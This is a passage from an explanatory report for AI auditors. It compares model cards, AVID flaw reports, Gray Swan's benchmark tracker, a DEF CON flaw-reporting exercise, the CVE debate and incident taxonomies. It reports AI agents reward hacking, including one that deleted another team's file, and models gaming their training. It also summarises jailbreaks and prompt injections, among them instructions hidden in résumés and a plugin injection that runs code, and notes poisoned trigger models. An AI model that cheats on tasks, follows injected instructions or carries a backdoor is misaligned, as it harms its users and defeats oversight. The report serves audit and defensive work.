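| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | 17% state technical limitations, 10% assess safety risks |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied models, 2025 | About 65% mention safety evaluation |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular models, 2026 | 67% cover intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |
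| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | 75% have safety-related fields |

The table doesn't show a trend over time, because each study counted something different. Erfan and colleagues' figures are probably too low. Their tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, yet *Learning From the Best* describes one in the card for Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. Keyword searches overstate how much is documented, because they count a card with one sentence about safety the same as a card with ten pages of test results.

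Popular models do seem to have better cards than the average upload. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that this was already true in 2022, when only 43% of Hugging Face models had a card but those models received 90.5% of downloads. Auditors are more likely to examine popular models than random ones, so the catalog's 2% figure is too pessimistic for most audits. Within the top 500 models, however, Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms in their cards than Alibaba used in its Qwen cards.

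The quality of the warnings has changed less. Chae and colleagues found that many developers still rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they tested the model or when it fails. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often mention safety, bias and limitations but seldom describe them in depth.

Frontier companies write far more. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents for five models released in 2025. They found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5 included tests by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk, while Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of AI agents and attempts by the model to game its training. Meta gave more space to Llama 4's environmental footprint. An auditor can learn a good deal from each document, but can't easily compare the models because the companies chose different subjects.

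Scores for these companies depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to rate public documentation and gave 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks. xAI was among the leaders, at around 80%. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Their index also covers training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, so a company can publish plenty of safety results and still score low if it reveals almost nothing about how it built the model.

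The average score on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues revised many of the indicators and added new companies, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Most of the companies reported tests for risk, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

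*Evaluation Cards* (2026) measured that last problem across 180 combinations of a model and a test for which both the developer and an outsider had published a result. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the developers supplied none. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the claims with the most serious consequences are the hardest to reproduce.

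### How much weight to give a developer's word

Developers know things about their models that nobody else can find out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give as examples the origin of the training data, the working conditions of the people who label it, and the costs of development. Developers may also have seen a model fail hundreds of times before release, so they may already know about weaknesses that an outsider could take weeks to discover, such as an emotion classifier's difficulty with "fear".

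Few developers have to share what they know about their models. According to Chae and colleagues, the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply mainly to models trained with more computing power than most developers ever use. For everyone else, writing a good model card takes time and brings little reward. Mamirov and colleagues point out that it can also reveal trade secrets.

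Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and some were frank about leaving things out. One, from a company, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

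Their review of 186 release reports supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 for the detail of their reporting on social impacts, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluators. The method partly explains this gap, because the team searched for outside studies on each subject but gave developers a zero for every subject they left out. It less easily explains the decline within companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest.

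These incentives make a developer's warnings more believable than its silence. A company has little reason to invent a specific fault in its own product, so an auditor should test any precise warning early. A vague disclaimer is easy to write and may be there only to deflect blame. A missing warning is almost no evidence of safety, since the developer may have looked and found no fault, not looked at all, or found one and decided not to mention it.

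An auditor with access to the company can ask which of these it was. For the hiring tool, the auditor would request the name of the base model, a list of what the vendor changed, and the test results that support each statement in the card. A vendor that copied the card will probably have no results of its own. In that case, the auditor should treat every statement in the card as untested.

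## Flaw and vulnerability reports: evidence from tests of named models and datasets

An auditor who can't rely on a vendor's word may find that someone else has already tested the same model. A flaw report records one observed failure of a named model or system, with the evidence needed to check it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, has collected such records since 2022. According to AVID's *FAQ*, the AI Incident Database covers failures of deployed systems, while AVID also holds reproducible details about particular models and datasets. AVID uses "vulnerability" to mean both weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and unintended failures such as demographic bias.

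### Vulnerabilities and reports in AVID

AVID records recurring failures as vulnerabilities and single occurrences of them as reports. Its documentation gives the example of AVID-2022-V001, gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an open language model released by Google in 2018 that fills in missing words. Two reports, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0002, support this entry. Each measures gender bias in a different context, with its own metric and dataset.

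The separation is useful because a bias score depends on the test as well as the model. Suppose one test counts how often a model completes a sentence about a nurse with "she", and another compares how insulting its sentences about women and men are. A developer could fix the first problem and leave the second untouched. Failing both tests is therefore stronger evidence than failing one that the model will be biased in a third context, such as ranking résumés, but an auditor would still have to test for it there.

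AVID's *Database* page sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. The examples here are invented:

| Type | Evidence | Example for a hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Qualitative, from one sample or a handful | One résumé drops in the ranking when the tester adds "women's chess club" |
| Advisory | Qualitative, from several incidents | Three employers describe the same drop |
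| Measurement | Quantitative, with data and a metric | Over 500 pairs of résumés, the women's versions score four points lower on average |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | The four-point gap exceeds the limit that the tester set beforehand |

AVID's original taxonomy has three domains: security, ethics and performance. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce its categories:

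| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Security | Software vulnerability; supply chain compromise; over-permissive API (an interface that gives outsiders too much access); model bypass; exfiltration, such as stealing a model; data poisoning |
| Ethics | Bias and discrimination; explainability; user actions, such as toxicity; misinformation |
| Performance | Data issues; model issues, such as poor accuracy; privacy; safety |

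These domains describe a failure's effect, which is the view AVID intends for auditors. A separate view for developers places the failure in one of six stages of work, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

A 2025 AVID report describes a model that rates text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. AVID labelled this an ethics problem, specifically one of fairness between groups, at the deployment stage. The evidence came from a 2022 tweet, which the developer had since added to the model card, so an auditor who found the fault in both AVID and the card would have only one observation.

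### The 2026 rebuild

Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's site but only ten reports, so most of the vulnerabilities had no visible supporting report. All 40 dated from 2022 or 2023.

AVID has since rebuilt the database. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announces 277 new reports and a narrower scope. AVID now covers only general-purpose AI models and what developers build around them, including assistants, software libraries, applications and agents. It keeps older records, such as AVID-2022-V001, as "legacy" entries. A purpose-built résumé ranker like Amazon's would probably be out of scope, but a screening tool built on a general-purpose language model would be covered.

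The first 175 reports in the 2026 list are of three kinds:

- 58 describe flaws in software, such as a way to read or overwrite files that should be out of reach.
- 66 describe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, or prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. The titles of 52 of them give the target only as multiple models, so an auditor who searches the titles for one model will miss them.
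- 51 are automated scans of a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, by the open-source tool garak.

None of the 175 titles mentions bias against a group of people, and AVID has not labelled any of the reports a "detection". The list would still be of some use for auditing a hiring tool built on Kimi K2, because one scan tested whether the model follows instructions hidden in a résumé.

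Majumdar includes applications on the grounds that many serious failures now happen at the level of the system. One example is a prompt injection in GPT Academic, a tool for reading and writing research papers, that lets an attacker run code on the computer hosting it. A record of the model alone would show that it sometimes follows hidden instructions, as most language models do. The danger comes from a plugin through which those instructions can cause code to run. The same model could not cause this damage in an application that only displays text.

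An auditor therefore can't learn from a model-only entry how bad a flaw is in a particular product, or whether the product's safeguards catch it. The entry can still be worth reading, because it may apply to hundreds of products built on the same model. The research on inherited bias suggests that AVID-2022-V001 is a good reason to test anything built on bert-base-uncased, whatever software surrounds it. If AVID adds mostly software flaws and jailbreaks from now on, it will become more useful to security teams and less useful to auditors looking for discrimination.

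AVID has also stopped adding vulnerabilities for now and accepts only reports because, Majumdar explains, practitioners have yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is. This is cautious, but it leaves auditors to work out which new reports describe the same underlying fault. The security, ethics and performance categories are now one taxonomy among several, and organisations can add their own. New tools import results directly from software such as garak, and one drafts a whole report from a web address. These tools should make the database grow faster, though an automatically drafted report can repeat any mistake on the page it came from.

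### Test recipes and tables of scores

AVID's reports give results for particular models. An auditor may instead need a description of how to look for a risk in an untested model. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski et al., 2023) proposes a format for such descriptions. A Risk Card describes one risk of language models, places it in existing taxonomies, and explains who could be harmed and what would have to happen for that harm to occur. It also gives sample prompts with the harmful outputs they produced.

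For the hiring tool, a card on gender stereotypes might list applicants as the people at risk and note that the harm occurs only if a recruiter acts on the output. The auditor would then adapt the sample prompts to résumés. The card would not include failure rates for current models. Derczynski and colleagues wanted people to choose the cards that matter for a given use and apply them by hand. This lets auditors account for context but makes it hard to compare results from two auditors.

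Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker runs the same tests on many models and publishes the scores. It has 17 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tests, and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each agent faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

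The scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, is uncertain. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injections hidden in material an agent reads.

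The unit of measurement matters too. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, which is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

*1 − (1 − chance per attempt)ⁿ*

After 20 attempts, this comes to about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some prompts never work however often someone repeats them. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, only 2.8% of messages broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of participants managed it at least once. Before calling a low score safe, an auditor should therefore decide how many tries a realistic attacker would have.

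Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents auditors from repeating the tests. The company pays for the public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker is useful for choosing between base models and for spotting a weakness to test. In an audit of a hiring tool, the scores are only background because the tool has its own prompts, data and users.

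### Two hundred flaw reports in two days

Gray Swan decides in advance what counts as a failure. When anyone can submit a report, somebody has to decide whether the reported behaviour is a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful prompts and answers. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

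The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. That makes the documentation the standard, so they wrote a new model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including support for all common uses of language models. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on three points:

- **Significance:** is the problem important?
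- **Evidence:** do the data support the claim?
- **Consistency:** does the behaviour contradict the documentation?

Most reports failed the first stage of review, most often because a hacker had found one prompt that produced a harmful answer and submitted it as a flaw. One working attack proves a vulnerability in ordinary software, but a language model's answers vary, and its developer may already have published a failure rate. A single harmful answer may therefore be consistent with the model's documentation.

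Suppose a model card claims that a filter blocks 95% of harmful prompts. Even if that is true, a hacker who tries 40 typical prompts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), so one success doesn't disprove the claim. If 12 of the 40 get through, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of that many failures would be less than one in a million if it were true. This reasoning holds only if the 40 prompts are a fair sample and the hacker reports all of them. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the prompts that the filter blocked. However, spot checks found reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

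Participants disliked the higher standard, and the panel changed its rules on the first day. It began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Hackers then produced jailbreaks in bulk to collect the smaller sum. By the end of the day, the panel had ruled that jailbreaks could win only the larger prize. One security engineer was frustrated at first when the panel rejected single prompts, then benefited from the $50 prizes, and was frustrated again by the ruling on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, the engineer learned to build a body of evidence and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the small prizes kept people involved, but that vendors should cap them.

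Another dispute concerned the wording of the card. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. Other documentation from the Allen Institute ruled out this use, but participants had not seen it, and the card's broad claims seemed to allow it. The panel accepted the report and added a disclaimer to the card. McGregor and colleagues say the disclaimer substantially reduces the chance of repeating two incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law. It would do so for developers who read the card, but a lawyer who uses OLMo through someone else's product would probably never see it, so the effect on actual filings could be small.

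Some harmful answers came from the way the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing directly. This setting was more permissive than the panel had expected and made jailbreaks easier. Tests of either model alone would not have revealed the problem. McGregor and colleagues therefore want developers to document performance for the whole system.

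McGregor and colleagues also compare two ways of writing a model card. A developer can allow every use except those it has found to be unsafe, as OLMo's card did, or it can list the uses for which it has evidence and rule out the rest. The second approach would help an auditor more. If hiring were not on the list, an employer who used the model for hiring would need to produce its own evidence. The drawback for developers is that a short list makes a general-purpose model look less general, and McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine both approaches.

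The exercise is better evidence about how to run a reporting scheme than about OLMo. Hackers mostly attacked the safeguards, as one would expect at DEF CON, so the reports provide little evidence about the model's other faults. The developer's staff also sat on the panel, although volunteers argued on the participants' behalf. Running the scheme took many people and much one-to-one help, and a company that receives reports about medicine or law would need specialists to judge them. McGregor and colleagues say the most valuable missing tool would have let participants label each answer themselves, for instance as safe or unsafe, so that the panel could check the count.

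*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists three obstacles to reporting flaws in general-purpose AI: there is no culture of reporting them, few companies have channels such as paid bounties, and outside testers have no legal protection. A short list of published flaws is therefore little evidence that a system is safe, as is a blank model card.

### The dispute over CVE numbers

Security researchers refer to software flaws by their numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the list that helped inspire both AVID and the AI Incident Database. The non-profit MITRE maintains CVE with backing from the US government's cybersecurity agency. People disagree about whether flaws in AI models should get CVE numbers.

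NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability must breach a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a CVE proposed for a model usually describes one of three other problems. The first is a bug in the software that loads or runs the model, in which case the software should get the CVE. The second is tampering with the model's files or data, which supply-chain checks handle better. The third is a statistical tendency, such as bias or memorising training data, which application developers have to design around.

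NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box. The database carries out the commands exactly as it should, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on. Similarly, a model that answers a malicious prompt is doing what it always does, and the application should have controlled access or caught the prompt. NVIDIA would ask two questions before assigning a CVE to a model:

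- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users to find and fix it?

Its answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, for example to make it misread any image containing a hidden trigger. Such a model is a distinct file that users can identify and stop using.

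Other researchers want a separate scheme for model flaws. They mostly accept that CVE is a poor fit. McGregor and colleagues say that "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for systems whose output varies. They cite the lawyers who filed invented cases. Nobody attacked anything, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. A scheme limited to security breaches would not cover that failure. McGregor and colleagues want a public database of flaws modelled on the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE entries with added detail.

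The format of the reports would also have to change. Sven Cattell, who founded the group that hosts DEF CON's AI events, told Axios that reporting bugs to AI companies requires a new approach (*The search for a new way to report AI model flaws*, 2024). Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. This would help companies decide which reports to handle first and recognise flaws that carry over from one model to another.

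Neither side wants to file gender bias as a CVE, but they disagree about whether a statistical fault in a model deserves a permanent public record. Bias and jailbreaks affect models in general, as NVIDIA says, but they affect some models more than others. On Gray Swan's test, one agent cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%. A company choosing between them would want to know that, and an application developer can design around a weakness only after learning how serious it is.

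NVIDIA's point about remedies is harder to answer. A CVE usually leads to a new version that fixes the problem for users who install it. But nobody can recall the copies of bert-base-uncased already in use, and each fine-tuned version may be more or less biased than the original. Any parallel scheme would have to decide whether those versions share the original's number, get their own, or get one only after a test. AVID, which has the most experience running such a scheme, has stopped issuing vulnerability numbers until there is an agreed definition.

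Until then, an auditor has to search both kinds of record. For the hiring tool, CVE entries would cover the software that stores and processes résumés, and AVID's reports might cover the model. If the auditor finds a new flaw in the model, the report should give the exact version, the prompts, the settings and the failure rate, because the flaw may have no identifying number to cite.

### What happened after researchers named products

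All of these schemes assume that publishing a flaw leads someone to fix it. The best-known test of this assumption is Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which followed up Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). *Gender Shades* published error rates for three companies' software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software did worst on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament, and added two companies that the first study had not named.

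| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and cut their errors sharply. The two unnamed companies did worse in the second test than all three, which suggests that publicity made a difference but that its effect did not spread far beyond the named companies. Amazon's error rate across all the photographs was only 8.7%, so a single overall figure would have hidden most of the problem.

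Five companies are too few to establish whether being named led companies to improve. Without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether those two had also improved, or whether the named companies would have released better versions anyway. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the original photographs, so the companies could have improved more on that kind of picture than on others. An auditor checking a repair should rerun the original test to see whether the reported fault is gone, then run a new one to see whether the vendor fixed anything the original test didn't cover.

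## How the three sources differ when sorted into the same categories

Rao and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether a second or third kind of record would add anything to an auditor's first. They sorted model-card warnings, repository entries and incidents into the seven MIT domains and compared the share of each source that fell in each domain. They conclude that the sources complement each other and that developers and researchers have "blind spots" for certain harms. The percentages support the first conclusion better than the second.

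### One set of categories for cards, frameworks and news

The comparison covers 37,401 risk mentions from model cards, 967 repository entries from 43 frameworks, and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. (The repository's first version had about 770 entries, also from 43 frameworks, so the two teams may have counted rows differently.) GPT-4o classified the model-card risks and the incidents by the same method. Rao and colleagues used the labels that the MIT coders had assigned by hand to the repository entries.

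| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40% together with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
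| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The researchers' 40% is the remainder after subtracting their other five shares. In the larger March 2026 repository, it consists of 14% for discrimination and toxicity and 26% for system safety.

To judge whether chance could explain a gap between two sources, Rao and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between their shares. They chose the Miettinen–Nurminen score method because the simpler z-test becomes unreliable when a share is close to 0% or 100%. The method takes each possible true difference, *d*, and measures how far the observed difference lies from it:

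*z = (observed difference − d) ÷ (standard error if the true difference were d)*

The interval contains every value of *d* for which *z* is between −1.96 and 1.96. If it excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

For malicious use, the simpler formula is easy to check and gives nearly the same result. The gap between incidents and repository entries is 5 percentage points (interval roughly 1 to 9), and the gap between incidents and model cards is 18 points (roughly 15 to 21).

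These intervals assume that the items in each source are independent. Repository entries are not, because each framework supplies about 22 of them on average and its authors choose them as a set. If the 967 entries contained only as much information as 240 independent ones, the interval for the researchers' gap would include zero. The developers' gap is large enough that its interval would still exclude zero.

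### What each group emphasises

Capability and bias make up 81% of developers' warnings in model cards and 51% of incidents in the news, so Rao and colleagues consider developers' concerns relevant despite the difference in share. Their examples include a capability failure in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a case of bias in which a Google image search for "CEO" showed 11 rows of men before the first woman, a Barbie doll.

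Socioeconomic harm, overreliance and loss of agency, and privacy and security make up a larger share of the risks in research than in incidents or developers' warnings. According to Rao and colleagues, these risks appear nearly three times as often in research as in incidents, and over ten times as often as in developers' warnings. But their combined shares are 37% for research, 14% for incidents and about 5% for developers' warnings, so the ratio of research to developers' warnings should be about seven. That ratio exceeds ten for socioeconomic harm and for overreliance, and is only four for privacy and security.

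The privacy gap comes from attacks on AI systems, not from leaks of sensitive information. Leaks and attacks each account for half of the repository's 12%. Leaks make up 7% of reported incidents, slightly more than their share of the repository, but attacks make up only 1%. Attacks may be rare, or companies may discover them and not disclose them.

Rao and colleagues worry most about malicious use, because both groups of experts give it a smaller share than it has among incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence for another 7%. The paper's examples are deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, and an endorsement of military support for a Taiwanese party, falsely attributed to a US congressman. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts write less about such harms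 because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

They also describe malicious use and misinformation as the largest share of incidents, but this holds only when the two are combined, at 35%, and compared with each of the other domains separately. Malicious use alone ranks third, after bias and capability.

### A smaller share is not always a blind spot

Researchers do not generally have a blind spot for malicious use, in the sense of failing to notice it, since 73% of the documents in the March 2026 repository name at least one risk in that domain. Rao and colleagues instead measured how much of each source the domain takes up.

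Shares have to add up to 100%, so a group that writes more about one subject automatically gives a smaller share to the others. Researchers write a lot about socioeconomic harm, which incident databases can hardly record because it builds up slowly. Developers use model cards mainly to describe a model's limits, so capability and bias naturally take up most of the space. The share for malicious use changes considerably when the comparison leaves out these domains:

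| Domains in the comparison | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| All except socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 21% | 23% |
| All except discrimination and system safety | 21% | 28% | 45% |

The misuse gap between researchers and incidents shrinks from 5 points to 2 when socioeconomic harm is excluded, and grows to 17 when bias and capability are excluded. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how much attention researchers pay to misuse. The developers' gap is large in every version. Rao and colleagues also say that developers have a distinct blind spot for privacy and security, but that gap disappears when bias and capability are excluded, because privacy and security then make up about 16% of both developers' warnings and incidents.

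The three sources also count different things. A repository entry is a category of risk that somebody chose to list, an incident is an event, and a model-card mention is a warning about one model. Rao and colleagues included copied warnings in the comparison, arguing that the same risk can also appear in several papers and the same harm in several news reports. The argument works for papers, whose authors mostly decide separately which risks to name, but not for news, because the comparison uses the database's 869 incidents rather than its 4,406 reports. Amazon's hiring tool counts once despite its 34 reports, whereas a bias warning can count again each time somebody uploads a fine-tuned model with the original card.

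It is unclear whether the published percentages include those copies at all. Rao and colleagues say that they compared all 37,401 mentions, but they report the same 44% and 37% for the catalog's 2,863 unique entries. The shares for malicious use and privacy match too. It would be quite a coincidence if thousands of copies left the mix of subjects unchanged, so they probably used one set of percentages for both. (They also give two figures for toxic content, 8% and 12%, and only 12% fits the 44% total.)

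Confusing the 2,863 warnings with the full set of 37,401 mentions barely affects the width of the confidence intervals, because most of the uncertainty in the developers' gap comes from the 869 incidents. It does affect the interpretation, since only the full set reflects how often each kind of warning appears on Hugging Face.

### How the labels affect the result

Some of the differences between the sources may come from the labelling, because people labelled the repository and GPT-4o labelled the other two. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks (about 3% of the total) under malicious use that the MIT coders had put elsewhere. If GPT-4o had labelled all three sources, malicious use might therefore have made up closer to 20% of the repository than 17%, unless GPT-4o also moved a similar number of risks out of the category.

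GPT-4o also assigned a single domain to cases that fit two, such as political deepfakes. Combining malicious use and misinformation avoids this problem and gives 14% for developers, 23% for researchers and 35% for incidents. The gap between researchers and incidents is then 12 points, which is harder to dismiss than the original 5.

A different taxonomy can change the results even more. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same catalog of developers' warnings into DeepMind's categories, which have no place for technical failures, many of those failures ended up under representation and toxicity. That category's share was over 62%, compared with 44% for the nearest MIT domain.

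Other methods would reveal more of this uncertainty. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, with 6,639 incidents. Three different language models classify each incident, and disagreement between them marks it as ambiguous. They can also label an incident as outside the taxonomy, as with a biased hiring tool. Rao and colleagues ran one model three times, so their results can't show whether another model would interpret the categories differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker team suggests scoring each incident's relevance to all seven domains, so that a deepfake could count partly as misuse and partly as misinformation.

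### How Rao and colleagues interpret the gaps

Rao and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their comparison: media coverage may bias the incident database, most model cards don't mention risks, the repository covers only part of the academic literature, and many developers are also researchers. They also suggest that the gap in malicious use could have a cause other than inattention. One broad risk, such as AI that generates realistic faces, can lead to many kinds of misuse, so a single entry in the repository could correspond to dozens of incidents.

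Rao and colleagues are less consistent about what a gap means. When researchers give societal harm a larger share than the news does, they call this forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and reporters are less likely to cover them. But they call it a blind spot when researchers give fraud a smaller share. Treating the two differently is partly justified. The roughly 130 fraud cases in the database are good evidence that fraud happens, whereas a lack of reports about job losses is weak evidence that AI causes none. But if news coverage is a poor guide to how common slow harms are, it can't establish what share of experts' attention fraud deserves.

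### A second coding, of 499 generative AI incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified a different selection of cases by hand. They searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository for incidents in which generative AI was at fault, and found 499. Two researchers practised on a tenth of them, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements. They could assign each incident up to two harms and as many contributing failures as applied. The commonest failures were:

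| Failure | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 (40%) | Someone uses the system to harm others, for example through fraud or sexual deepfakes |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 (17%) | The developer gathers data indiscriminately, often without consent |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 (16%) | Someone uses AI where others expect human work |
| Hallucination | 56 (11%) | The system presents false information as fact |
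| Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 (7%) | The system fails to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish |

The most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft, with 108 cases, and political manipulation, with 95. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. When a lawyer submitted AI-invented legal cases to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the lawyer should have checked the output. A scheme that allowed only one label per incident would have left out one of these causes.

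The study supports the claim that malicious use accounts for much of the reported harm, and suggests its share is higher for generative AI than for AI in general. The 40% is not directly comparable with the 22% that Rao and colleagues found, because the cases it counts can also involve other failures. The two studies also draw on many of the same cases, so they share any bias in what people report. Li and colleagues did not examine what developers or researchers had written, so their results can't confirm that either group overlooked anything.

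The figures also include unconfirmed harm, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

Bias is much less prominent in this study, where stereotyping appears 12 times and unfair differences in performance 10 times. Discrimination and toxicity make up 27% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted. Victims notice a deepfake far more easily than a biased ranking, so an auditor of a generative hiring tool can't infer from these counts that bias is a minor risk.

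*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, examined 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and reached rather different conclusions. It used language models to classify what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it, a method Rao and colleagues later adopted. Li and colleagues report that the study found most incidents were not malicious and the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Both studies found that harms to autonomy were the most common.

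Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That probably explains part of it, since a deepfake usually targets someone other than the user, whereas a faulty product often harms the user. But one study relied on language models and the other on people, so some of the difference may come from the method. The findings on malice conflict less than they seem to, because malicious use can be the most common failure among incidents involving generative AI even if only 22% of all incidents are malicious.

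### How the sources have changed since January 2025

The repository that Slattery and colleagues maintain has grown from 967 entries to 1,725. Yet among the five domains with a separate figure in both versions, no domain's share has changed by more than one percentage point.

The incident database has changed much more. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, almost twice as many as Rao and colleagues had. The mix of incidents is different too. In one version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 329 of the 426 malicious cases. Among the 1,498 incidents that Giudici, Sarabia and Vei analysed,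 the malicious share was 38%.

Part of the rise from 22% could come from a change of classifier. The tracker used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*), while Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o. The two approaches clearly differ on some categories. Rao and colleagues' 4% share of 869 incidents would mean about 35 cases of socioeconomic or environmental harm, yet the tracker assigned only 24 of its 1,498 incidents to that domain. But a change of classifier can't explain the high figure for 2025 within the tracker's own results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness had fallen every year since 2021, and that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reports.

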